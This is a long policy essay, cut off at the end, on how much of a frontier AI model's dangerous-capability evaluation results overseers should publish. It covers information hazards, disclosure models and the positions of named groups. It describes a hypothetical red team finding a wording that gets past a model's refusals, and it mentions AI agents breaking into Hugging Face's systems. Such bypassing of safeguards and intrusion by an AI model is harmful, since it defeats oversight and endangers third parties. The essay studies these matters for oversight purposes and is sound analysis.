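# Transparency and secrecy about dangerous AI capabilities among public-interest overseers

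## What is being kept secret, and why does it matter to overseers?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Even the groups that want to oversee these companies on the public's behalf disagree about how much of the test results should be made public. Some would restrict the details, and sometimes access to the systems themselves, to vetted people, while others want the audits and the evidence published.

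People in the field call these companies frontier developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier model" to mean a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can help cause severe harm. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outside evaluators run others, often shortly before a model goes on sale.

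### One finding, five possible secrets

Suppose an outside evaluator tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons. It recruits people with a little training in biology and gives them a planning task that resembles, but is not, a step in growing a dangerous pathogen. Half of them may search the internet, and the other half may also use the model. The people with the model do far better. This is called a human uplift study, and it is one of the methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The evaluator then has biologists question the model at length, which evaluators call red teaming. The biologists find a wording that gets past the model's refusals, and the model tells them how to fix a laboratory problem that amateurs usually can't solve.

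The developer plainly should learn of this finding, since it has to repair the safeguards. The case for telling the government is nearly as clear, because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, national-security experts who hear of a new biological capability can propose further tests or new controls. Who else should be told, and in how much detail, depends on the part of the finding in question, because the evaluator's work contains at least five things that somebody might keep secret.

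The rules of the review determine who picks the evaluator, what access the evaluator gets, how long the work may take and which result would oblige the developer to act. These rules contain no biology, yet an outsider may find them missing or too vague to use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticizes it for not specifying what that means in practice. The paper also reports that the AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who knows how little time the evaluators had will read a reassuring result with more caution.

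The headline finding is the overall result without the detail behind it. Here it might be that the model gives substantial help to people with little training and has crossed the developer's threshold for biological risk. A legislator could act on that finding, and it would be of little use to a would-be poisoner.

To judge whether the headline is true, a reader needs the methods and evidence: how many people took part, what the comparison group could use, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and who graded the answers. Testers may miss an ability that a more determined user would find. They may also overstate one, for instance by refining their technique on the same tasks they later score. The AI Security Institute guards against this by keeping the two sets of tasks separate, and it also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Someone who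 has only the headline cannot tell whether the evaluator made any of these mistakes.

The hazardous detail is the part of the finding that would itself help someone cause harm, in this case the laboratory remedy and the wording that got past the refusals. Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators with deep access, who can learn ways around the safeguards and weaknesses in the filters that screen for harmful use. Those details would help an adversary if they leaked.

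The last item is the model itself. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model on their own machines. Some developers publish the weights, but many keep them private and let customers send questions through an interface. The model differs from the other items on this list because it can regenerate what the evaluator left out of the report, so removing the laboratory remedy from a document achieves little if any customer can get it by asking the model.

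These five things overlap. A set of test questions about pathogens is part of the method, but some of the questions may also be hazardous. The AI Security Institute designs its tests around specific pathways to harm, and notes that working out those pathways in detail often requires highly sensitive information about them and about the people who might follow them. A full explanation of why an evaluator chose a certain test could therefore reveal part of a pathway. The usual remedy is redaction, which means removing passages from a document before sharing or publishing it. A careful editor can remove a laboratory step and leave the statistics. But companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since details of training and design would help their competitors, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out line whether it was removed for safety or commercial reasons.

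*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a standard example. An attention hazard is the narrower risk that publicity points harmful actors to a possibility they had overlooked, even if the facts were already available. The laboratory remedy is clearly an information hazard. The headline finding is at most an attention hazard, since it might give someone the idea of trying the model. How much weight that deserves depends on what such a person could already have done.

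Kolt and colleagues sort what a developer knows into three classes and propose who should receive each. Only government would receive information about how the developer built the model and where people use it. Information about risks and harms, and information about safeguards, would go to government, to other developers that take part in the scheme, and to independent experts in universities and civil society. The general public would receive none of the three. The scheme is sensible, but it sorts information more by subject than by danger. Participating rivals would receive evidence that a model has biological capabilities, while the class reserved for government includes the commercially sensitive material. Kolt and colleagues concede that the classes overlap, and they give worked examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity to show where the boundaries between them might be.

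### The overseers and their claim to know

A public-interest overseer is a group outside industry and government that claims to check AI developers on the public's behalf. The British institute does much of the same work but is part of government, so it does not count. The groups that do count include AI safety organisations, some of which run their own evaluations, as well as civil-rights groups, academics who audit models, and open-source developers, who build on models whose weights are public. They disagree about which of the five things the public should see, but they can all check only what they can find out.

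The fullest theory of why such groups should have a place in regulation, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), predates the present AI industry. When the same inspectors deal with the same firms year after year, each side can learn to trust the other, and the agency can drop pedantic enforcement in return for real effort from the firm. But the same familiarity also encourages corruption and capture, in which the agency comes to care about the firm's interests at the expense of the law. The book's remedy is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the process as a third party. The group and all its members get access to "all the information that is available to the regulator". The group also takes part when the agency and the firm make their deals, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

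Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest illustration is workplace safety, where an elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit, receives the inspection report and later correspondence, and can bring an enforcement action if the inspector will not. They report that most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws along these lines. Kolt and colleagues give independent experts a more modest role, in which they receive safety information and advise government on what developers should report.

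The information condition holds the other two up. A representative who has not seen the evidence can only nod or object on principle, and a lawsuit without evidence will fail. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that ignorance makes a group behave worse, and they do it with some game theory. In an example they take from the political scientist John Scholz, a polluting firm can honour the purpose of the law or evade it, and the agency can enforce flexibly or by the letter. The agency's score is the tons of sulphur that stay out of the air each year:

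| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm honours the law's purpose | 100 | 125 |
| Firm evades the law | 50 | 75 |

Suppose a citizens' group has the same aims and the power to enforce, but can't tell whether the firm is honest. If the group puts the probability of honesty at β, its expected gain from strictness is β(125 − 100) + (1 − β)(75 − 50), which is 25 tons for any β. The group therefore always presses for strictness. The firm gets no credit for good conduct, so it has less reason to behave well.

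In a single encounter, a fully informed group would prefer strictness too, so the sum proves less than it seems to. Information matters when the encounters repeat. A group that can see what the firm did last time can be lenient with an honest firm and strict with a cheat. If that keeps the firm honest, the result is 100 tons a year, compared with 75 under mutual hostility. Groups that regulators lock out can't do this, and they do best, in Ayres and Braithwaite's phrase, to "hurl missiles across the fence". An AI overseer that hears only that a developer's safeguards were adequate is in the same position. It can't tell a company that tested hard from one that barely tested, so it has to either trust every release or oppose them all.

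The information should go to all the members, not just their representative, because a company can win over a representative as well as a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the representative's job contestable, which means that rivals inside the group and rival groups outside it must be able to see what she agreed to and try to take her place. They think only a few members need to read the minutes. They recall that in an Australian consumer federation that one of them headed, former representatives read the reports often enough to bring about an occasional ousting. Having more groups also helps, because if each of N groups costs as much to win over as the agency does, a firm that wants a favour must pay N + 1 times as much.

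It is unclear how far these arguments can be relied on. *Tripartism* (1991), the article by Ayres and Braithwaite that preceded the book, calls its case "purely theoretical" and asks for trials to find out where it holds. A published critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they do not take the subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and doubts that their recommendations would make regulation serve the general welfare any better. The book also reports evidence that seems to count against tripartism. Scholz compared workplace-safety enforcement across thirty-four American states and found it less effective where labour was more involved, as measured by the number of workers' complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may itself prompt the complaints, and that a right to complain is a very weak form of participation. The reply is fair,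 but it mostly shows that tripartism has not been tested, not that it works.

Secrecy conflicts with the information condition far more than with the other two. Negotiators can meet in private, and a court can hear some evidence in private, but giving a laboratory remedy to every member of a large campaigning group effectively publishes it. Ayres and Braithwaite's definition makes no exception for secret or hazardous information, and their examples suggest why. They were thinking of factories, car safety and nursing homes, where an inspection report may embarrass the owner but will not teach a reader to hurt anyone. The closest they come is a note on "confidential caucusing", which lets the parties talk in private as long as they eventually present what they agreed for open discussion. That secrecy ends when the deal is done, whereas the hazardous detail in a biological evaluation may have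 to stay secret for as long as the method works.

One way to ease the strain is for the regulator never to take possession of the laboratory remedy. The condition entitles the group only to what the regulator has, so nobody would owe the group the remedy. But the regulator would then have to take the evaluator's word on the most serious point in the report.

The strain also varies across the five things. Every member of every group could read the rules of the review at little risk, and in most cases the headline finding too. The methods and evidence are harder to share, because a sceptical member needs them most and hazardous passages are scattered through them. The hazardous detail itself cannot go to "all its members". A group could send one vetted representative to read the whole report under a promise of silence, but its members would then have no way to check whether she had let the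 company off lightly. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on that check to keep her honest.

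## Which overseers want what kept back, and which want it published?

In their published statements, AI safety groups and civil-rights groups both ask developers and governments to publish the rules of a review and its headline finding, and both accept some secrecy. They differ more over whether to publish the methods and evidence, and over who should get the model. The dispute is commonly described as safety groups asking for secrecy and civil-rights groups asking for openness, but that description fits these statements poorly.

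Overseers disagree about how broad an existing exception to public disclosure should be. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies promised to be open with the public about how they manage severe risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the commitments, the companies should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments. A company can read the exception as broadly as it likes, and the exception covers trade secrets as well as dangerous information.

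### The rules and the headline finding

Both industry critics and AI safety advocates complain about secret rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, objects that the White House has not published its framework for reviewing unreleased models. The government's evaluations are also secret, so the public can't judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who helped shape them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, has a similar complaint. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its plan for a federal law, describes the Trump administration as blocking model releases on "unspecified criteria".

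Under ARI's plan, a regulator would set minimum standards, and each large developer would write a safety framework to meet them. The framework would state how the company tests for each risk, why those tests are good enough, and which results oblige it to act. The regulator would publish every framework in a public catalogue. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for catastrophic risks, similarly called for developers to disclose their policies on when to scale up, how to report dangerous capabilities and how to reduce the risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, went a little further in its 2025 comments on a draft report for California, asking developers to explain as well how they decide that they have reduced the risks enough to release a model.

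Most of the safety groups want the headline finding published as well. ARI would require evaluation results to come out when a model is publicly released, followed by regular risk reports. The duty to publish results does not extend to models that a company uses only in-house, although ARI's safety standards do cover them. ARI also wants the government to receive confidential quarterly reports on how far each company has automated its own AI research. The public would get an annual report that combines the companies' data, which may not show which company is furthest ahead.

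METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more tentatively suggests that the government consider requiring "(partial) disclosure" of the most important test results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes a dashboard of all its model scores, even though it might seem to have the strongest reason to keep them secret. The dashboard covers more than three years and nine companies, and SecureBio reports there that frontier models have overtaken its human experts. Anyone can look up which model does best on a test of practical virology. SecureBio evidently thinks the value of warning people outweighs the risk of drawing attention to dangerous capabilities.

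Others on the safety side want earlier disclosure. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public should hear about a new capability closer to when the company notices it.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues come closest to the stereotype, with a scheme that leaves out the general public. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, so the safety side does include people who would keep most findings within a closed circle. But their scheme covers what developers report to that circle, and it would not stop a government from requiring a public summary as well.

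### The methods and evidence

CDT thinks a rating such as "low" or "medium" risk is of little use by itself, because independent researchers can't check it and it is too crude to guide a regulator. CDT wants developers to publish enough scientific detail for outside experts to "analyze, critique, and replicate" the tests, because the science of testing is young and even honest testers make mistakes. It cites an outside evaluation of OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of mathematics problems, which gave substantially different results from OpenAI's own. It also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which developers met an average of 37 out of 100 indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. CDT points out that companies made most of this progress voluntarily and that some had begun to reverse it.

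Researchers who study catastrophic risk have run into the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines the biological tests that companies describe in the reports they issue with new models. Epoch found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked by computer, because these usually come with sample questions. For the other tests, the companies disclosed too little to show what a given score meant. Benchmarks made up about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and only 40 per cent of Anthropic's, so a company can run more varied tests yet tell the public less.

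SecureBio's own rules meet much of what CDT wants. SecureBio says that for each assessment it discloses which tests it ran, what tools and settings it used, which version of the model it had and for how long. But it keeps some of its questions private and gives developers only summary scores on them. It withholds these questions from developers because a company that has seen them can train its model on them, which makes the score meaningless.

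The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that wants the public to have more say over AI, also accepts this kind of secrecy. Its paper *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with sixteen experts, compares training on the test questions to seeing the exam paper before the exam. The institute suggests that regulators keep the details of some evaluations confidential. It also blames a lack of transparency for making evaluations easy to manipulate, but its complaint is that outsiders know too little about the models and the companies, and hiding test questions from a company doesn't worsen that.

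Withholding the questions still conflicts with CDT's position, since nobody can fully replicate a test without them. One solution would be to publish a few sample questions and let an independent evaluator repeat the test with new ones. CDT already wants companies to give "qualified" outside evaluators access to models before release, so it accepts that some checks will be limited to selected evaluators.

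METR relies more heavily on that kind of access. Four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and they could remove their own confidential material from what METR published. METR says future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see. It asked for more access in July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full inquiry might take months, so a narrower one could give the public the basic facts first. CDT would give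 any competent reader more of the underlying evidence, while METR has concentrated on getting much deeper access for a few outsiders.

### The hazardous detail

Nobody in either camp is campaigning to publish the laboratory remedy. SecureBio withholds such material, and decides what to withhold by checking it against a set of topics that models should refuse, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. METR expects some tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to overlap heavily with classified information. CDT acknowledges that a duty to disclose raises concerns about security, privacy and trade secrets, and adds that in the United States the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak.

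It is less clear where the hazardous detail begins. At a National Academies workshop on biology and AI, one speaker, Diggans, called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard. Until such norms exist, two careful evaluators may redact different paragraphs of the same report and have no agreed standard for settling the difference.

### Would sharing results speed up AI?

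Some people on the safety side have a worry about publication that is unrelated to recipes for weapons. They fear that a clear account of what models can do, and where they fail, will help the industry build stronger ones sooner. Paul Christiano responded to them in his 2023 piece *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had founded the center, and the team later became METR.

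Christiano wanted evaluators to share their tasks, results and detailed accounts of a model's strengths and weaknesses. He would even share some information on how to build better agents (programs that let a model carry out a job in many steps) where this was hard to separate from the results. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and that governments act mainly on what they believe AI can do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

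He granted that publication would also attract investment and give researchers ideas, but he expected the effect to be small. The people advancing AI already know what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Silence may not hold back much either, since within two months of GPT-3's release, users had independently discovered several times that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

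Part of the case for sharing is a calculation about timing. Suppose that better agents bring progress forward by one day now. They also use up easy improvements that somebody would have made later, and Christiano guessed that this would slow later progress by half a day, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. The world then loses one day at today's value and gets back half a day at double the value, so there is no net loss: −1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0. If the later slowdown is only a fifth of a day, the result is −0.6, a net loss to weigh against the benefits. Overall, Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, which he called a wild guess.

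The numbers are too uncertain to settle the matter, and Christiano was writing mostly about the risk that AI systems take control from people. He did not weigh the danger that a published test would help a poisoner, so his argument supports publishing results and most methods, but not the laboratory remedy.

Christiano said he knew of no clear statement of the opposing case that dealt with these points. The nearest thing to one on the same forums is a rule of thumb from researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They picture a race between making AI safe and making it powerful, in which nobody knows how much work either still needs. Under the rule, a researcher whose result adds *s* to safety and *c* to capability should publish it only if *s/c* is higher than the same ratio for all the research still to come. Some who favour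 such caution care much more about keeping results from other AI researchers than from the public. Others in the same discussions reply that a small community shouldn't write such rules without consulting the wider field.

The rule is hard to apply to an evaluation, because a test doesn't make any model safer by itself. Its *s* depends on how developers and governments respond to the result, which is what people disagree about. Christiano believed that most safety researchers agreed with him about sharing. He expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI takeover, to remain opposed, even though people wildly underestimating a model is central to Yudkowsky's own accounts of how things go wrong.

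### The model

Most AI safety organisations have stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, according to Scott Alexander, a blogger who shares many of their concerns. He made this claim in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), disputing the suspicion, common among supporters of open weights, that safety groups want to ban them. He knew of no group that focused mainly on opposing open weights. A few had proposed policies that would make open weights unviable, but they treated this as a side effect. Alexander was neutral himself, partly because he thought a fight would use up the safety movement's political capital and fail.

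METR fits Alexander's description. In its statement to the government, it argues for protecting weights from theft so that whoever controls them can still choose between open release, access for trusted partners and no release at all. ARI is harder to call neutral. Its plan would let senior officials order a developer to recall a model that risks severe harm, at first for 72 hours and then for longer if they ask a court in time. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. ARI wants to stop an emergency, so this is the kind of side effect Alexander had in mind, but it would still be serious for a developer that wanted to release its weights. Alexander's claim is also only one observer's impression, and he asked readers to tell him of any group he had missed.

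Hugging Face joined more than a hundred companies in signing a 2026 letter in favour of open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", because scholars can modify and study them more freely than closed ones. CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute ask for less: enough access for independent assessors to do their work. SecureBio wants the same, and also asks for versions without the safety filters, which few people would give to the public before release.

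The table sets out these positions. A dash means that the statements described above don't settle the point.

| Group | Rules | Headline finding | Methods and evidence | Hazardous detail | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Publish | Publish at least part | Deep access for outside investigators | Some secrecy for security | Secure the weights, then decide |
| SecureBio | Publish | Publish | Publish, but keep some questions private | Withhold | Unfiltered access for evaluators |
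| ARI | Publish | Publish at release; reports on automated research stay confidential | Publish how the company tests, and why | – | Power to halt or recall |
| Kolt and colleagues | – | Officials, developers and experts | Officials, developers and experts | Not for the public | – |
| CDT | Publish | Publish, with detail | Publish enough to replicate | Accepts that security is a concern | Early access for qualified evaluators |
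| AI Now Institute | Publish | Publish | Publish the benchmarks | – | – |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | – | – | Keep some tests from developers | – | Access for outside assessors |

### Which harm comes first

Some of these differences follow from what each group fears most. ARI's plan covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and loss of control, but not discrimination. Discrimination matters a great deal to CDT, which works on civil rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that evaluations often ignore the experience of the people AI systems affect.

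Suppose an audit finds that a model marks down job applicants with foreign names. Publishing the whole audit, including the names and scores, would help rejected applicants challenge the decision and would hardly teach anyone to discriminate. A group that has this sort of audit in mind will treat full publication as the normal case. Someone who tests models on virology will not, because part of the evidence is itself dangerous.

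People who worry about concentrated power see the secrecy as part of the harm. Sending findings only to officials and chosen experts may reassure someone who fears a poisoner, but it does much less for someone who fears what the government and the company might do with a capability nobody else knows about. Ibrahim said that governments and other bodies with access might be using harmful capabilities and "we wouldn't know". The open-weights letter published by Microsoft (2026) appeals to a related concern by promising Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on".

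Other disagreements would remain even if everyone ranked the harms in the same order. Christiano and Yudkowsky both rank AI takeover first, but they disagree about whether knowledge of a model's abilities does more to make people careful or to make them move faster. CDT and SecureBio could agree completely about the danger of pathogens and still have to decide who may see the test questions.

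## When does publishing a dangerous finding make harm more likely?

The argument for withholding a finding is that publication sometimes helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against it. This concern applies especially to dangerous-capability evaluations. Bostrom notes that an adversary faces a vast search for the most effective way to do harm, and that defenders' conclusions become more useful to the adversary as defenders get better at finding their own worst weaknesses. An evaluator who tests a model for biological risk does part of that search, with experts and access that a would-be attacker could not get.

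The evaluator can also withhold a finding from the public while privately warning the developer and the government, who can act on it. An overseer that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw one that people have already copied. Those who favour restriction conclude that publication is justified only if it achieves something a private warning can't, and if that benefit outweighs the help it gives attackers.

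### The kinds of hazard

Only a handful of the about thirty kinds of information hazard in Bostrom's typology fit capability findings. The laboratory remedy in the earlier example is a data hazard, which is specific information that someone could use directly. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail, because someone with the skill can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. The news that a particular model can get amateurs past a particular obstacle is an idea hazard, even if an editor has redacted every laboratory step.

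An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens an adversary, such as a hostile state that learns which model is worth stealing. A development hazard comes from technical progress itself, such as the risk that published results will speed up AI. Christiano tried to answer this concern in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*.

A finding can fit one of these descriptions and still be worth publishing. Bostrom doesn't try to determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

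### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Soldiers and computer-security experts have opposite slogans about secrecy. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, set the military's "loose lips sink ships" against the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and asked how disclosure could both harm security and improve it. His answer, as Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes it, depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He gives each combination a name:

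| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

When a dangerous finding would greatly help both defenders and attackers, it makes sense to share it only with the defenders, if they can be distinguished from the attackers.

Swire thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield may surprise an army that gets one chance to cross it, but a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly with almost no effort and learn a little from each failure, so a flaw in the firewall is unlikely to stay hidden. The two hazardous details in the biological evaluation differ in the same way. Users can try thousands of wordings against a model's refusals, and somebody will probably rediscover the one that worked. Each failed attempt at a laboratory procedure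 uses up materials and takes days, so the remedy may stay secret for much longer, at least while the model's safeguards hold.

Disclosure is more useful when the defenders are numerous, unknown to whoever holds the information, and under nobody's command. Secrecy suits an army because it knows its own people and can order them to change their defences. A developer is a single, known defender of its own model, so an evaluator can report the dangerous wording to it without publishing anything. The world's hospitals are much harder to reach privately, but they need a warning more than the laboratory remedy.

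Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire wrote as if disclosure covered every detail, which its supporters do not ask for. The objection applies well to AI evaluations, where the headline finding and the laboratory remedy belong in different cells of the table.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied similar reasoning to AI research. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with two arguments from computer security, that attackers could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had not checked whether these arguments held for AI.

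Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another, and whether they could use it. They place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A state weapons programme may be able to make a finding about pathogens itself, while most amateurs may be unable to use it even once it is published. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, every finding gets published, so they want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

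Whether publishing makes harm more likely depends partly on whether defenders have a fix, what it costs and how quickly it spreads. Software flaws can be fixed cheaply and quickly. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Some viruses, however, are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. Research that helped someone make such a virus would give defenders little they could use.

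Locks fall somewhere in between. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. He said that no simple remedy was completely effective short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. When they wrote, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the benefits of openness beyond security, such as helping to hold laboratories to account. They were also writing about research papers, and some capability findings are more like software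 flaws. If an evaluator finds a gap in a model's filters, the developer can close it for all its customers at once.

### The argument as an inequality

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model "semi-mathematical", since he ranks each factor high or low without assigning numbers. With a few simplifying assumptions, the main factors can be written in one line. Let K be the number of attackers who would know the method anyway, and N the number who would learn it only from publication. Let f be the additional share of attacks that defenders would stop with publication, compared with a private warning. Suppose each attacker makes one attempt, and all attempts are equally dangerous.

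Without publication, K attacks get through. With publication there are K + N attacks, and defenders stop a share f of them. Publication therefore makes harm more likely when

(K + N)(1 − f) > K, which is the same as N(1 − f) > Kf.

In the second version, the left side is the number of new attacks that get through, and the right side is the number of old attacks that publication prevents. The size of the disaster doesn't appear, because it would multiply both sides equally. A deadlier pathogen makes a wrong decision more harmful, whether the mistake is publishing or withholding, but doesn't by itself favour secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly say that higher stakes amplify the consequences of disclosure, good or bad. This reasoning fails if publication lets attackers do something worse than they could before, because the new attacks would then need more weight than the old ones.

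In an example with invented numbers, a hundred people would attack if they knew how, and 20 of them would find out without the evaluator's help. The evaluator has already told the developer and the government about a biological finding, and is deciding how much of it to publish.

| What the evaluator publishes | New attackers (N) | Share of attacks stopped (f) | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
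| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| The headline finding | 1 | 10% | 18.9 |
| The headline and redacted methods | 3 | 20% | 18.4 |
| Everything, including the hazardous detail | 40 | 25% | 45 |

Publishing the headline leads some hospitals and legislators to prepare. Adding the redacted methods persuades sceptics and lets other scientists correct mistakes, which improves the defences further. Adding the laboratory remedy does little more for the defences but helps many more attackers. On these numbers, the evaluator should publish the redacted methods and withhold the remedy.

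The case for full publication depends most on f, the share of attacks that defenders stop. They would have to stop more than two-thirds of the attacks for publishing everything to reduce the harm. They might manage that against a software flaw. Suppose the attacks are spread evenly over a year and a patch stops 90 per cent of them once it is in place. If the patch arrives after one month, it stops 82.5 per cent of the year's attacks, only 10.5 of the 60 get through, and publication reduces the harm. If an equally good remedy takes nine months, it stops only 22.5 per cent, 46.5 get through, and publication increases the harm.

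Publication can also lead to fewer successful attacks when K, the number of attackers who already know the method, is larger. If 80 of the hundred attackers already knew it, and full publication still informed half of the rest, there would be 90 attacks. Stopping a quarter of them would leave 67.5, fewer than the 80 that would succeed without publication.

The case for publishing the methods is weaker than it looks in the table. Publishing them has no net benefit if a careless redaction helps five new attackers instead of three, and it does net harm if the redaction helps more than five. Even the headline does net harm if it gives three people the idea instead of one. Two people who agree about everything else will therefore reach different answers if only one of them trusts the editors.

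Real attacks may be spread unevenly over the year. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws that became fully public with flaws whose details went to a limited audience. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, although the total volume stayed the same. If attackers hurry, more of them strike before the patch is ready. The patch may also go unused. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organisations that rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. Software and biology do differ, but the difference is smaller for these organisations than for a large technology company.

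Nobody has reliable values for K, N or f in a biological case. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that only limited methods exist for putting probabilities on catastrophic AI scenarios. Two overseers can still use the inequality to find which number they disagree about and what they would need to measure to settle it.

### A warning about toxic molecules

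In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that a drug-design model could also design poisons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that a small change to the model's goal made it search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers published the result as a warning but withheld the operational detail.

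The researchers never made any of the molecules, so they showed that the search was easy but not that the new substances would work as predicted. A person who wanted to use one would still have to make it. But the warning carried an idea hazard, since a chemist who already worked with such models might need little more than the idea. Holding back the detail gave more protection against people with less skill. The redaction lowered N in the inequality but couldn't bring it to zero without removing the warning as well.

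The benefit is just as hard to measure. People who build these models can't guard against a misuse they have never thought of, and a private message to one company would not have reached the whole field. Chemists have worked on defences, and *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers restricting the data that models learn from. It is unclear how much of that work the 2022 warning prompted. Urbina and colleagues' compromise seems reasonable, but it rests on an untested judgement about who would read the paper.

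### What novices did in a laboratory

N also depends on whether people can use what they read. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with beginners in a real laboratory. The trial compared people with and without access to AI models, so it bears only indirectly on publishing a report, but it does show how far written guidance takes someone who has never done the work.

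The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that screen for harmful use. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

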